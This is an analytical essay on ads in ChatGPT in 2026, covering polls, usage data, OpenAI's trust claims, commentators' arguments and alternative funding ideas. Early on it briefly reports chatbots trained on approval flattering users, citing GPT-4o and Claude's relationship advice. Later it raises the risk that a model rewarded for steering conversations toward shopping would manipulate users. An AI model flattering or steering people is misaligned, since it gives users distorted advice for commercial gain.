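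OpenAI could make a better estimate with its own data, because ads reached different countries at different times. Suppose free use rose by 9% in the US after ads arrived there, and by 7% over the same weeks in a country that had the same new model but no ads yet. If use would otherwise have changed by similar percentages in both countries, the two-point difference would be a first estimate of the effect of ads on use. But it would miss the effect of anything OpenAI had trained into the model itself, as would a comparison of accounts with and without ads.

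### Ads beside the other causes

Training a chatbot on people's approval can make it flatter them, even when no advertiser is involved. GPT-4o showed this, and Claude's relationship advice suggests it too, though Anthropic blames a mixture of empathy, pressure from users and one-sided stories. Growth targets then make a company slower to object, because a flattering model brings people back. Companies that don't sell ads can have growth targets too.

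Advertising may have played a part in 2025. OpenAI was working on ads by December, and a company that expects to sell ads has a reason to build a large, loyal audience first. But none of the published accounts connects OpenAI's ad plans to the April update.

Ads clearly make it more expensive for OpenAI to hold back a version of ChatGPT that people use more. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it gave up some return visits, but extra visits from free users used computing power and earned nothing from advertisers. At the $3 billion annualized run rate of early December 2026, a version that raised ad-supported use by 5% could bring in up to $150 million a year in ad revenue, before the cost of the extra answers. The figure would be lower while OpenAI still has ad space it can't sell. If its testers again say that a popular update feels off, OpenAI will have that revenue to weigh against their judgement.

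## Surveys and usage data on whether ads cost trust

Users can also put pressure on OpenAI by leaving ChatGPT or paying to remove the ads. Many people told pollsters in 2026 that they disliked the idea of ads in chatbots, but far fewer said they would pay to avoid them, and ChatGPT kept gaining users after the ads began. It is harder to tell whether those users trust it less, because OpenAI has the best data and has published almost none of it.

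### What people told pollsters

Disliking ads, leaving because of them and paying to avoid them are different things, and few polls cover all three. Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports a poll about trust. EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026) gives the details of that poll, which Ipsos ran online before ChatGPT had any ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports a survey of what people said they would do, which finished on the day the ads started. *I'm one of America's top pollsters and I've got a warning* (Johnson, 2026), by the head of the polling firm Outward Intelligence, covers both attitudes and willingness to pay.

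In an undated study, the British pollster YouGov asked recent users of AI tools similar questions. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) reports the most recent survey in this section, which the Harris Poll conducted. The publisher makes ad-blocking software, so it benefits when people worry about ads.

| Poll | Sample | Dislike or worry | Would accept ads | Would avoid ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
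| Ipsos | 1,085 US adults, 27–28 January | 63% would trust results less | – | – |
| Forrester | 409 users in the US, UK and Canada, 6–9 February | – | 83% would keep using free versions | 6% would switch to a paid plan |
| Johnson | US adults, published 27 February | 41% call AI ads intrusive | 40% choose free with ads | 8% would pay monthly |
| YouGov | British adults who had used AI in the past three months | – | 21%, plus 45% depending on how intrusive the ads are | 21% prefer a paid or limited version |
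| Adblock Plus | 2,066 US adults, 19–21 May | 72% are concerned about chats being used to target ads | – | – |

Only 6% to 8% of people said they would pay. YouGov's figure was higher, at 21%, probably because the option it offered included using a limited version, which might be free. OpenAI gives free users a similar choice between paying for Plus and accepting fewer messages. YouGov's headline finding that two-thirds of users are open to ads is a generous reading, since most of that group said it would depend on the ads.

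Forrester's 83% is the best-known figure, but its sample is weak. Forrester polled members of an online research community and didn't weight their answers to match any country's population. Johnson's article omits the sample size and the wording of the questions, and about half of his respondents apparently chose neither to pay nor to use a free service with ads.

Ipsos' 63% may reflect views on sponsored answers more than on the ads ChatGPT now shows. Ipsos described OpenAI's plan as putting paid placement in ChatGPT's responses, and its respondents couldn't yet have seen the separate boxes that ads now appear in. Prompting people about trust may also have raised the figure. On 23 June the survey company Pollfish, working for Adblock Plus, told 150 US adults that assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot had begun to carry ads, and asked how they felt about it. Answering in their own words,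 17% expressed annoyance, 14% resignation and 9% the view that ads are a fair price for a free service. Only 7%, about ten people, mentioned trust in the answers. Many people will agree that ads reduce their trust when a pollster suggests it, but trust doesn't seem to be the first thing they think of.

People may also not know what counts as an ad. Baines's *Have consumers actually seen ads in AI chat tools?* reports that 49% of US consumers said they had seen "advertising or branded content" in an AI chat tool. That matches the share of US adults who used chatbots at all in February, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The samples differ, but some of these consumers were probably counting ordinary brand mentions.

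### Trust in ChatGPT before and after the ads

The polling firm Morning Consult regularly asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". Net trust is the share who trust the brand minus the share who don't. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares April 2025 with April 2026, when ads had been running in the US for under three months.

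Over that year, OpenAI's net trust in the US fell by 2.2 points and Anthropic's rose by 1.4. Both changes could be due to chance. Even with 5,000 people surveyed a month, the largest sample Laughlin mentions, scores from two single months could differ by about three points for OpenAI and two for Anthropic without any change in opinion. Around three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic.

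The figures for ChatGPT in other countries look worse for OpenAI at first:

| Country | Ads in ChatGPT by the end of April | Change in ChatGPT's net trust | Change in Gemini's net trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Since 9 February | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| Canada | Planned for the weeks after 26 March | −3.1 | +0.5 |
| Australia | Planned for the weeks after 26 March | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| UK | No | +4.6 | +4.6 |
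| Germany | No | +4.5 | +9.6 |
| Brazil | No | +8.2 | +29.3 |

Laughlin gives changes in trust for 15 countries, and trust in ChatGPT fell only in the US, Canada and Australia, which were among the first to get ads. If ads were the cause, one would expect the biggest fall in the US, where they had run longest, but the US had the smallest of the three. Australians had seen ads for a few weeks at most. ChatGPT also did worse than Gemini in countries without ads, and the gap was much wider in Brazil than in the US.

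Average US trust in the ten leading AI brands began falling after October 2025, before OpenAI had announced any ads. Laughlin links the decline to news about layoffs, privacy, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on mental health. The changes in trust for individual brands also don't match how they earn money. Microsoft's Copilot, which has carried ads since 2023, lost 0.6 points, while Perplexity, which seems to have shelved its ads, lost 5.4.

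### Downloads and visits after the Super Bowl

Anthropic's commercials brought Claude new users. Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, uses estimates from the app research firm Appfigures:

| Date in 2026 | Claude downloads per day |
|---|---|
| Mid-January | 63,000 |
| Early February, after the first clips appeared online | 116,000 |
| 8 February, the day of the game | 170,000 |
| 17 February | 225,000 |

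Ariel overstates the effect of a single commercial by crediting it with the whole rise. Downloads had nearly doubled before the game, and Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February, the day after it published its pledge. It released another, Sonnet 4.6, on 17 February, the day downloads peaked. The commercials, the pledge, the news coverage and the models all reached people within two weeks, so their effects can't be separated using download counts. Downloads of the rival apps Ariel tracked were flat or down in the week of the game, so the rise wasn't part of a general increase in chatbot downloads.

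ChatGPT's downloads fell only 2% from their mid-January level. ChatGPT had about 1.8 million downloads a day in January, eight times Claude's February peak. Downloads can't show whether people left ChatGPT, because someone can install Claude and keep ChatGPT.

The bank BNP Paribas estimated that Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the Super Bowl and visits to its website by 6.5%, according to EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%*. ChatGPT's daily users rose by 2.7% and Gemini's by 1.4%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad*. Even if ChatGPT had been only five times Claude's size, it would have gained more daily users than Claude did, and in February the gap was probably much wider. Claude's growth therefore didn't come with a visible exodus from ChatGPT. But this doesn't mean that people welcomed the ads in ChatGPT, because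 OpenAI had its own Super Bowl commercial.

### The Pentagon dispute

Less than three weeks after the ads began, a different dispute drew a much larger reaction from users. Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude and lost its contract with the US defence department on 27 February. OpenAI then signed a deal with the department. Claude became the most downloaded app in the US the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and users spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT".

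The app research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) also reports that daily uninstalls from then until 3 March averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days, a period that included the Super Bowl and the first weeks of ads. Lee reports no similar jump when the ads started, though she wasn't looking for one and many users may not have seen an ad yet.

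So ChatGPT's users can leave quickly when something angers them, but the ads don't seem to have angered them nearly as much as the Pentagon deal did. Even that deal had only a modest effect on use at first. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% that Saturday, but Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull.

Later figures for Claude are also hard to use as evidence about ads, because they mix the effects of the commercials, the new models and the Pentagon dispute. By 2 March, Claude's free users had risen by more than 60% since the start of the year and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the Super Bowl effect may have faded before then. News reports put Claude in the top ten after the game, but Lee's rankings place it more than 20 places below the top spot on 22 February. It reached the top spot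 on 28 February.

### ChatGPT's growth through 2026

OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February, according to The American Bazaar, and 1.2 billion by December. Ads didn't stop ChatGPT from growing, but it might have grown faster without them, and much of the growth may have come from countries that had no ads for most of the year.

ChatGPT did lose market share to its rivals, but the decline began long before the ads. Feedbagel's *Claude Surpasses ChatGPT in Per-User Revenue* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share was 81% in March 2024 and dropped below 50% in March 2026, an average loss of about 1.3 points a month. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates for the end of May, which gave ChatGPT 46.4% of the market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. ChatGPT therefore lost roughly another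 3.5 points from March to the end of May, which is about the same pace as before or slightly faster.

Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts time spent on ChatGPT at about 215 minutes per user per month. The figure for Claude rose by 40 minutes to 120, so time spent on an ad-free assistant can also grow.

OpenAI hasn't published how many people cancelled Go, upgraded to escape ads or took the ad-free version of the free plan. Total subscriptions rose after February, but people also upgrade for better models and higher limits. According to Sensor Tower, about 13% of Claude's iPhone and iPad users pay, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's. That gap can't be attributed to ads either, because Claude attracts more people who use it for work.

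The missing upgrade figures matter for OpenAI's incentives, because ads could earn the company more by pushing users to subscribe than through ad sales. Suppose 100 free users see ads worth $4 a year each, the rough figure from the accounts, and 6 of them move to Plus, as would happen if people did what they told Forrester in its poll. The new subscriptions would bring in $1,440 a year, and the ads less than $400.

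Some people avoid the ads without paying or leaving. Adblock Plus says its browser extensions blocked about 25 million ads on ChatGPT between 30 April and 17 August. They blocked 2.8 million in the last week, above the weekly average of 1.6 million, but the number of ads had also grown. Others say they would use the privacy settings. In Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 US users of AI assistants, 25% said they would leave the assistant's memory on but opt out of ad targeting. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many ChatGPT users have done so.

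### Using a chatbot without trusting it

People often keep using things they don't trust much. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February. According to The Next Web, 44% used ChatGPT, while 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly. Chain Store Age's *Despite trust issues, consumer use of AI search grows* describes a survey of 1,008 US consumers in which 70% said they had used AI more for product searches over the past year. The share who found it more helpful than ordinary search had fallen from 82% to 54%.

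User growth is weak evidence that ads haven't reduced trust. Someone might visit ChatGPT as often as before but stop telling it about their debts, or start checking every product it recommends. Anthropic's argument was largely about personal conversations, so a better test would be whether people confide in ChatGPT less often after they start seeing ads, compared with similar people who see none. Only OpenAI could measure this.

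### OpenAI's statements about trust

OpenAI made its first claim about trust on 26 March, six weeks into the test. It wrote that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics", that few people dismissed the ads and that the ads were becoming more relevant. It cited these results as reasons to expand to other countries. The update appears in English in *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), the Thai version of OpenAI's February announcement.

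OpenAI didn't explain what the metrics were, and it gave no figures, sample size, margin of error or comparison group. The metrics could be survey answers, thumbs-down ratings or return visits, though return visits would measure use rather than trust. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence, because people who ignore ads don't dismiss them, and people who have stopped using the chatbot no longer see them.

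The August statement was even weaker than "no impact", which at least implies a comparison. OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong", but a trust score could drop from 80% to 75% and still be strong.

OpenAI would need results from the random trial already described, in which some free users see no ads, to make the claim convincing. Comparing free users with Plus subscribers wouldn't isolate the effect of ads, because the two groups differ in other ways, probably including income. In Morning Consult's May survey, people earning over $100,000 trusted AI companies on balance (+11), while those earning under $50,000 distrusted them (−22). Free users would therefore probably report less trust than subscribers even if the ads had no effect.

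OpenAI would also have to survey the people who left. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users trust ChatGPT before the ads start. The ads cause 30 of them to lose trust and quit, and 30 users who never trusted it quit as well. Of the 940 who remain, 670 trust ChatGPT, or 71%. The score has risen by a point, although 30 people lost trust because of the ads and nobody gained any.

A test can also show "no impact" because it was too small to detect one. If 70% of users trusted ChatGPT, OpenAI would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop, and about 33,000 to detect a one-point drop. It has more than enough users for either test.

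OpenAI could show that its measure works by publishing how the score changed after 28 February. If the score barely moved while people were deleting the app at three times the usual rate, the measure probably isn't sensitive enough to detect the effect of an ad under a recipe.

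## How commentators judged the two approaches

Most of the best-known commentary appeared in January and February 2026, when hardly anyone had seen an ad in ChatGPT. Much of it was prediction, and events have since tested some of it. Other arguments depend on value judgments, such as how much privacy a free service is worth, so data from ChatGPT won't settle them.

### Whether the commercials were fair

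Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, was one of the harshest critics of Anthropic's commercials. He and Andrew Sharp discussed them on their podcast, Sharp Tech, in the week before the Super Bowl. In his summary of the episode, Sharp called the commercials "deceptive", wrote that Thompson "hated" them and described Altman's response as "spot on".

The Next Web's *Anthropic spent millions on Super Bowl ads to roast OpenAI* called the campaign "advertising dressed up as principle". The article argued that the films were satire rather than a fair comparison of products, because OpenAI had announced nothing like a chatbot that interrupts an answer to advertise breakfast cereal. It also said the films turned a practical question about costs and access into a story about a good company and a bad one.

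The marketing professor Scott Galloway admired the campaign. In its newsletter, his company Prof G Media answered Altman's complaint about accuracy with "Maybe that's true. But no one cares." That may be sound advice about advertising, but it doesn't answer the charge of dishonesty, because an effective commercial can still mislead people.

Thompson himself had given a better reply on 27 January, a week before the films appeared. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, he called OpenAI's planned ads "terrible" because OpenAI would match them to the conversation. If an ad is obviously connected to the answer, he said, users will suspect that the answer is connected to the ad. He compared OpenAI's promise of independent answers to a T-shirt that answers a question people ask only because of the T-shirt. So he thought that Anthropic had misrepresented the format and that the real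 format would raise much the same suspicion that the films play on, and the two views are consistent.

The critics are right about the format, which anyone can check. Finding out whether the films misled people would require asking viewers how they think ChatGPT's ads work, and none of these commentators offered such evidence. How literally accurate a comic commercial should be is a matter of judgement.

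Several writers also found it ironic that Anthropic bought ads to complain about ads. City AM's *Why OpenAI and Anthropic are really fighting about ads* judged this less contradictory than it seemed, because Anthropic was telling customers and regulators that it didn't intend to become a media business. Anthropic objected to ads inside conversations with an assistant, and its own ads ran during a football broadcast.

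### Access, and who can afford to refuse ads

Besides complaining about the commercials, Thompson made a broader case for ads. He asked how a company could believe that AI makes the world better and not embrace ads, when most people in the world have far less spare money than anyone in San Francisco. He also thinks ads do some good in themselves, because they let small businesses find customers anywhere and have shown him products on Instagram that he was glad to discover. He has a personal interest in the matter, since he says that not hating ads helped his newsletter, Stratechery, grow. It relies on subscriptions, though by November it also had a sponsor, the payments company Stripe, as he disclosed in *Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction* (Thompson, 2026).

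Thompson's favourite example is search. He said that ads let the US president use the same search engine as the man on the street. The comparison doesn't fit ChatGPT well, because OpenAI reserves its more capable models for people who pay at least $20 a month. Thompson concedes that the free product is much worse than the paid one. Ads could narrow the gap, but closing it would take far more ad revenue per user than OpenAI earned in 2026.

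Thompson also argued that people's behaviour shows their real preferences. He said they would rather see ads on Facebook than pay for it, and he thinks "most people don't care". In two polls from 2026, only 6% to 8% of people said they would pay to avoid chatbot ads, which supports his claim that people prefer ads to paying. But many of the same people called the ads intrusive or worried about their chats, so the polls don't support his claim that most people don't care.

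City AM argued that Anthropic can call itself ad-free, "at least for now", because its revenue comes mainly from businesses and paying subscribers. The companies' accounts support this. How much credit Anthropic deserves for a promise that cost it little is a question of values, but the promise protects Claude's users equally well either way.

The best reply to the access argument is that a free chatbot can be funded without ads beside its answers. Businesses largely pay for free Claude. Google's search engine and YouTube fund Gemini, and Thompson found it "hilarious" that the head of Google's AI laboratory was surprised by OpenAI's ads when ads fund that laboratory. But this reply works much better for Google and Anthropic than for OpenAI, which had no other business profitable enough to pay for its free users.

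### Hitzig's warning about later ads

The most detailed warning came from Zoë Hitzig, an economist. She spent two years at OpenAI helping to decide how it built and priced its models, according to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. She resigned on 9 February, the day the ads began, and two days later The New York Times published her essay "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she doesn't think ads are bad in themselves, since models are expensive to run and ads bring in money.

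She objected because people had for years told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, creating what she called an unprecedented "archive of human candor". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she argued in the essay that turning that archive into an advertising tool creates a serious risk of manipulation.

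Hitzig expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its published principles, but she worried about later ones, because a company that depends on ad revenue has a growing reason to override its own rules. She gave the example of Facebook, which once promised users control over their data and let them vote on policy changes, but later abolished the votes. She repeated the argument about incentives later in February, in an interview for GBH's *Do Ads Ruin AI Search Results?*

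Facebook's record doesn't establish that OpenAI will go the same way. Two things may restrain OpenAI, though both are weaker than they look. Nearly all of its consumer revenue still comes from subscriptions, which users can cancel, whereas Facebook had little to sell except advertising. But paid plans offer an escape only to people who can afford them. OpenAI has also published its principles, so a plain breach would be embarrassing, but it can rewrite them without asking anyone.

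Events up to December don't show whether Hitzig or OpenAI was right. OpenAI hadn't clearly broken any of its principles, but both had expected the early ads to comply with them. Its test of Sponsored Agents, however, moved in the direction Hitzig feared.

CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, had the same worry. It wrote that ads bring in a second customer, the advertiser, who has "the real money", and that the developer then starts shaping its users for advertisers instead of shaping the tool for its users. The claim about money is wrong for 2026, because OpenAI's revenue came mostly from subscribers and businesses. Even at the holiday peak, ads made up only about 6% of its annualized revenue.

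In April, the technology writer John Battelle learned that OpenAI planned to build an ad business of more than $100 billion within four years. In *First Person Singularities, Epistemic Supply Chains, and Load Bearing Euphemisms*, Battelle (2026) called the plan "utterly bonkers". He wrote that OpenAI could manage it only by exploiting what it knows about people's intentions in ways that would make today's internet ads look "quaintly non-intrusive".

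The forecast is good evidence for one step in Anthropic's argument, that ads become part of a company's revenue plans. Battelle's claim that only intrusive ads could produce the forecast revenue is more doubtful, since higher prices or a larger audience would also increase revenue.

### Personal conversations

Galloway thought the commercials worked because they recognised how people really use chatbots. He said on his podcast that companies talk about productivity, but that the top use of AI is "therapy". He imagined someone revealing signs of depression and the chatbot suggesting Lexapro, an antidepressant (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam*).

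Galloway gave no data for the claim about therapy. Anthropic would have benefited from making the same point, but it claimed much less in its pledge. But his argument doesn't depend on therapy being the top use. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users told it something they would otherwise save for a therapist, that would be 12 million people a week.

OpenAI's rules on answers and sensitive topics also forbid the Lexapro scene. But Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, had found a gap in those rules before the ads started. On 22 January he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

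In his letter to Altman, Markey (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had announced "important safeguards", including placing ads at the bottom of answers. He then asked what happens after a sensitive conversation ends. Suppose someone talks to ChatGPT during a crisis on Monday and asks for a soup recipe on Thursday. OpenAI had promised not to show an ad during Monday's conversation, but its announcement didn't rule out using that conversation to choose Thursday's ad. Markey called this kind of later use "not only possible but predictable".

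When the ads began, OpenAI said that it also used past chats to choose them, which made his question more pressing. Outsiders could investigate it with simulated accounts, as researchers have already done to study who sees the ads. Half the accounts would discuss sleeplessness and low mood, and a few days later all of them would ask for the same recipe. If the first group saw more ads for supplements or meditation apps than the second, the earlier conversations had probably influenced the choice of ads.

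The experiment would show whether spillover happens but not whether it is wrong. Some people might welcome an ad for a meditation app after a bad week, while others would feel that ChatGPT had passed on a secret, even if the advertiser never learned who they were.

Markey also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether either had made, or intended to make, commercial agreements that would affect how its chatbot is trained or what it recommends. Such influence would be harder to see than ads. Anthropic published its pledge eight days before his 12 February deadline, but the pledge left the question of commissions open.

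Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, had a milder version of Galloway's worry. At Davos on 21 January, he said there was "nothing wrong with ads", which had paid for much of the consumer internet. But he thought nobody had yet worked out how ads fit with an assistant that is supposed to work for its user. He was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so fast, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), and said Gemini had "no plans" for ads.

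Hassabis distinguished assistants from search, where people make clear what they are looking for. The distinction has some merit, since ads suit a search for "cheap tents" better than a conversation about a marriage. But it also protects Google's own search ads, and people ask chatbots for cheap tents too. Having "no plans" is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's pledge. Markey's letter to Anthropic mentions a December 2025 report, which Google denied, that Google had told advertisers to expect ads in Gemini during 2026.

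City AM added that ads in a conversation change how people see the answers, even when the answers stay the same. Thompson assumed the same in his T-shirt joke. The assumption sounds right, but the experiments on chatbot ads haven't tested it with ChatGPT's ad format.

### "Coke vs Pepsi"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, called the dispute "a bit of Coke vs Pepsi" in *Super Bowl Matchup*, with two slightly different products competing for more or less the same market. He did see some real differences. He wrote that Anthropic supports regulation, while OpenAI had only said it did, and that, as far as he could tell, Anthropic looked after its business customers better.

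His remark about the market has proved fairly accurate for business customers, who now supply most of both companies' revenue. It is less accurate for consumers, because far more of them use ChatGPT than Claude. For someone with free accounts on both, the difference over ads is considerable.

OpenAI also insisted that the companies were different, but it emphasized control rather than ads. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control," as quoted in Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Someone who fears a company deciding who may use AI more than a company selling ads could accept every fact about the ads and still prefer OpenAI, because that disagreement is about values.

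Galloway took the opposite view from Marcus and compared the campaign with Apple's "1984" commercial, which cast IBM as Big Brother. He teaches that a brand's claim has to set it apart, matter to customers and last. Anthropic's promise set the company apart, and the polls suggest that the promise matters to quite a few people. It is less certain to last, because Anthropic reserved the right to change its mind.

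In March, after Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the US, Battelle (2026) suggested in *Will Anthropic Pivot to Consumer?* that Anthropic might become a major consumer platform, which would make its promise more expensive to keep. City AM thought both companies were responding to the same pressure, the cost of running their models.

### Other ways to pay for free users

Hitzig didn't accept that the only choices were ads or a service for people with money. The first alternative her essay proposed was a surcharge on businesses that use AI for valuable work that employees used to do. The money would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. Her model was the fund that US telephone companies must pay into, which helps keep service affordable in rural areas and for poorer households.

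The companies' revenue roughly indicates how large the surcharge would have to be. At the third quarter's pace, OpenAI earns at least $20 billion a year from businesses. Anthropic earns about $54 billion from them, if they still supply 80% of its revenue.

| What the surcharge would pay for | Cost per year | Rate on OpenAI's business revenue | Rate on both companies' business revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
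| Replacing ChatGPT's ads at the August run rate | $1 billion | 5% | 1% |
| Replacing ChatGPT's ads at the December run rate | $3 billion | 15% | 4% |
| All free ChatGPT use, at an assumed $1 per user a month | $13.2 billion | 66% | 18% |

Hitzig would charge only for some kinds of work, so the actual rates would be higher. Even so, a surcharge across the industry could replace the ads of 2026 without raising prices much. OpenAI would find it hard to introduce one alone, because a business facing a 15% increase could take its work to Anthropic. A law could solve that problem, but Anthropic's customers would then pay for ChatGPT's free users. Whether that is fair depends on whether one sees a chatbot as a basic service, like a telephone line, or as one product among many.

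Her second proposal accepts ads but gives an independent body binding power over how the company uses people's conversations. She pointed to German law, which gives workers seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. An independent body would provide the outside check that both companies' promises lack. If it could see OpenAI's training goals and product targets, it could settle questions that outsiders can't, such as whether the company rewards its models for steering people towards shopping.

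Hitzig also suggested handing control of users' data to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, lets its members decide who may use their health records. A chatbot has to read a conversation to answer it, so a trust could control only later uses of the data, such as ad targeting or training. A trust also wouldn't fund the chatbot, and its members might vote for ads if OpenAI offered higher message limits in return.

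Thompson wanted OpenAI to build a general profile of each user, as Meta does, and show ads unrelated to the current question. An ad for running shoes under a tax question would give users no reason to doubt the tax advice. This approach would also weaken OpenAI's incentive to steer conversations towards products, since any ad could appear in any conversation. But OpenAI would still have an incentive to keep people talking, and it would benefit from learning as much as possible about everyone.

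Thompson thought Google could do even better by keeping Gemini permanently free of ads and using what it learns there to choose ads on YouTube and its other sites. In his letter to Anthropic, Markey noted that Meta had announced a similar plan to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram using people's conversations with its chatbot. He objected to this practice, writing that companies "must not repurpose those exchanges to inform advertising". The two men could agree on every fact about how such a system works and still judge it differently, because Thompson cares most about whether people can trust the chatbot's answers, while Markey cares more about what happens to the conversation.

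OpenAI has since moved part of the way towards Thompson's design, with ads aimed at lists of particular people and a test of more visual formats. On 30 November Thompson turned to shopping with AI. He argued that the purchase is the least interesting part and that the value lies in an assistant that understands a problem and fills the cart, which he called a big opportunity for Meta. He quoted the advertising analyst Eric Seufert, who expects the main role of outside assistants in shopping to be "ad-supported discovery", in which the assistant finds products and the user buys them on the shop's own site.

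After first asking questions, Senator Markey proposed a law, the Youth AI Privacy Act. His office says it is meant to curb "the business incentives that drive harmful design choices", including designs that encourage compulsive use. The bill would stop companies from using minors' data to profile them. Companies could use what a minor types only to reply or to deal with safety problems. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could all enforce the bill, according to his office. Its rules would apply with or without ads, so they would bind subscription companies too, but they wouldn't protect adults.
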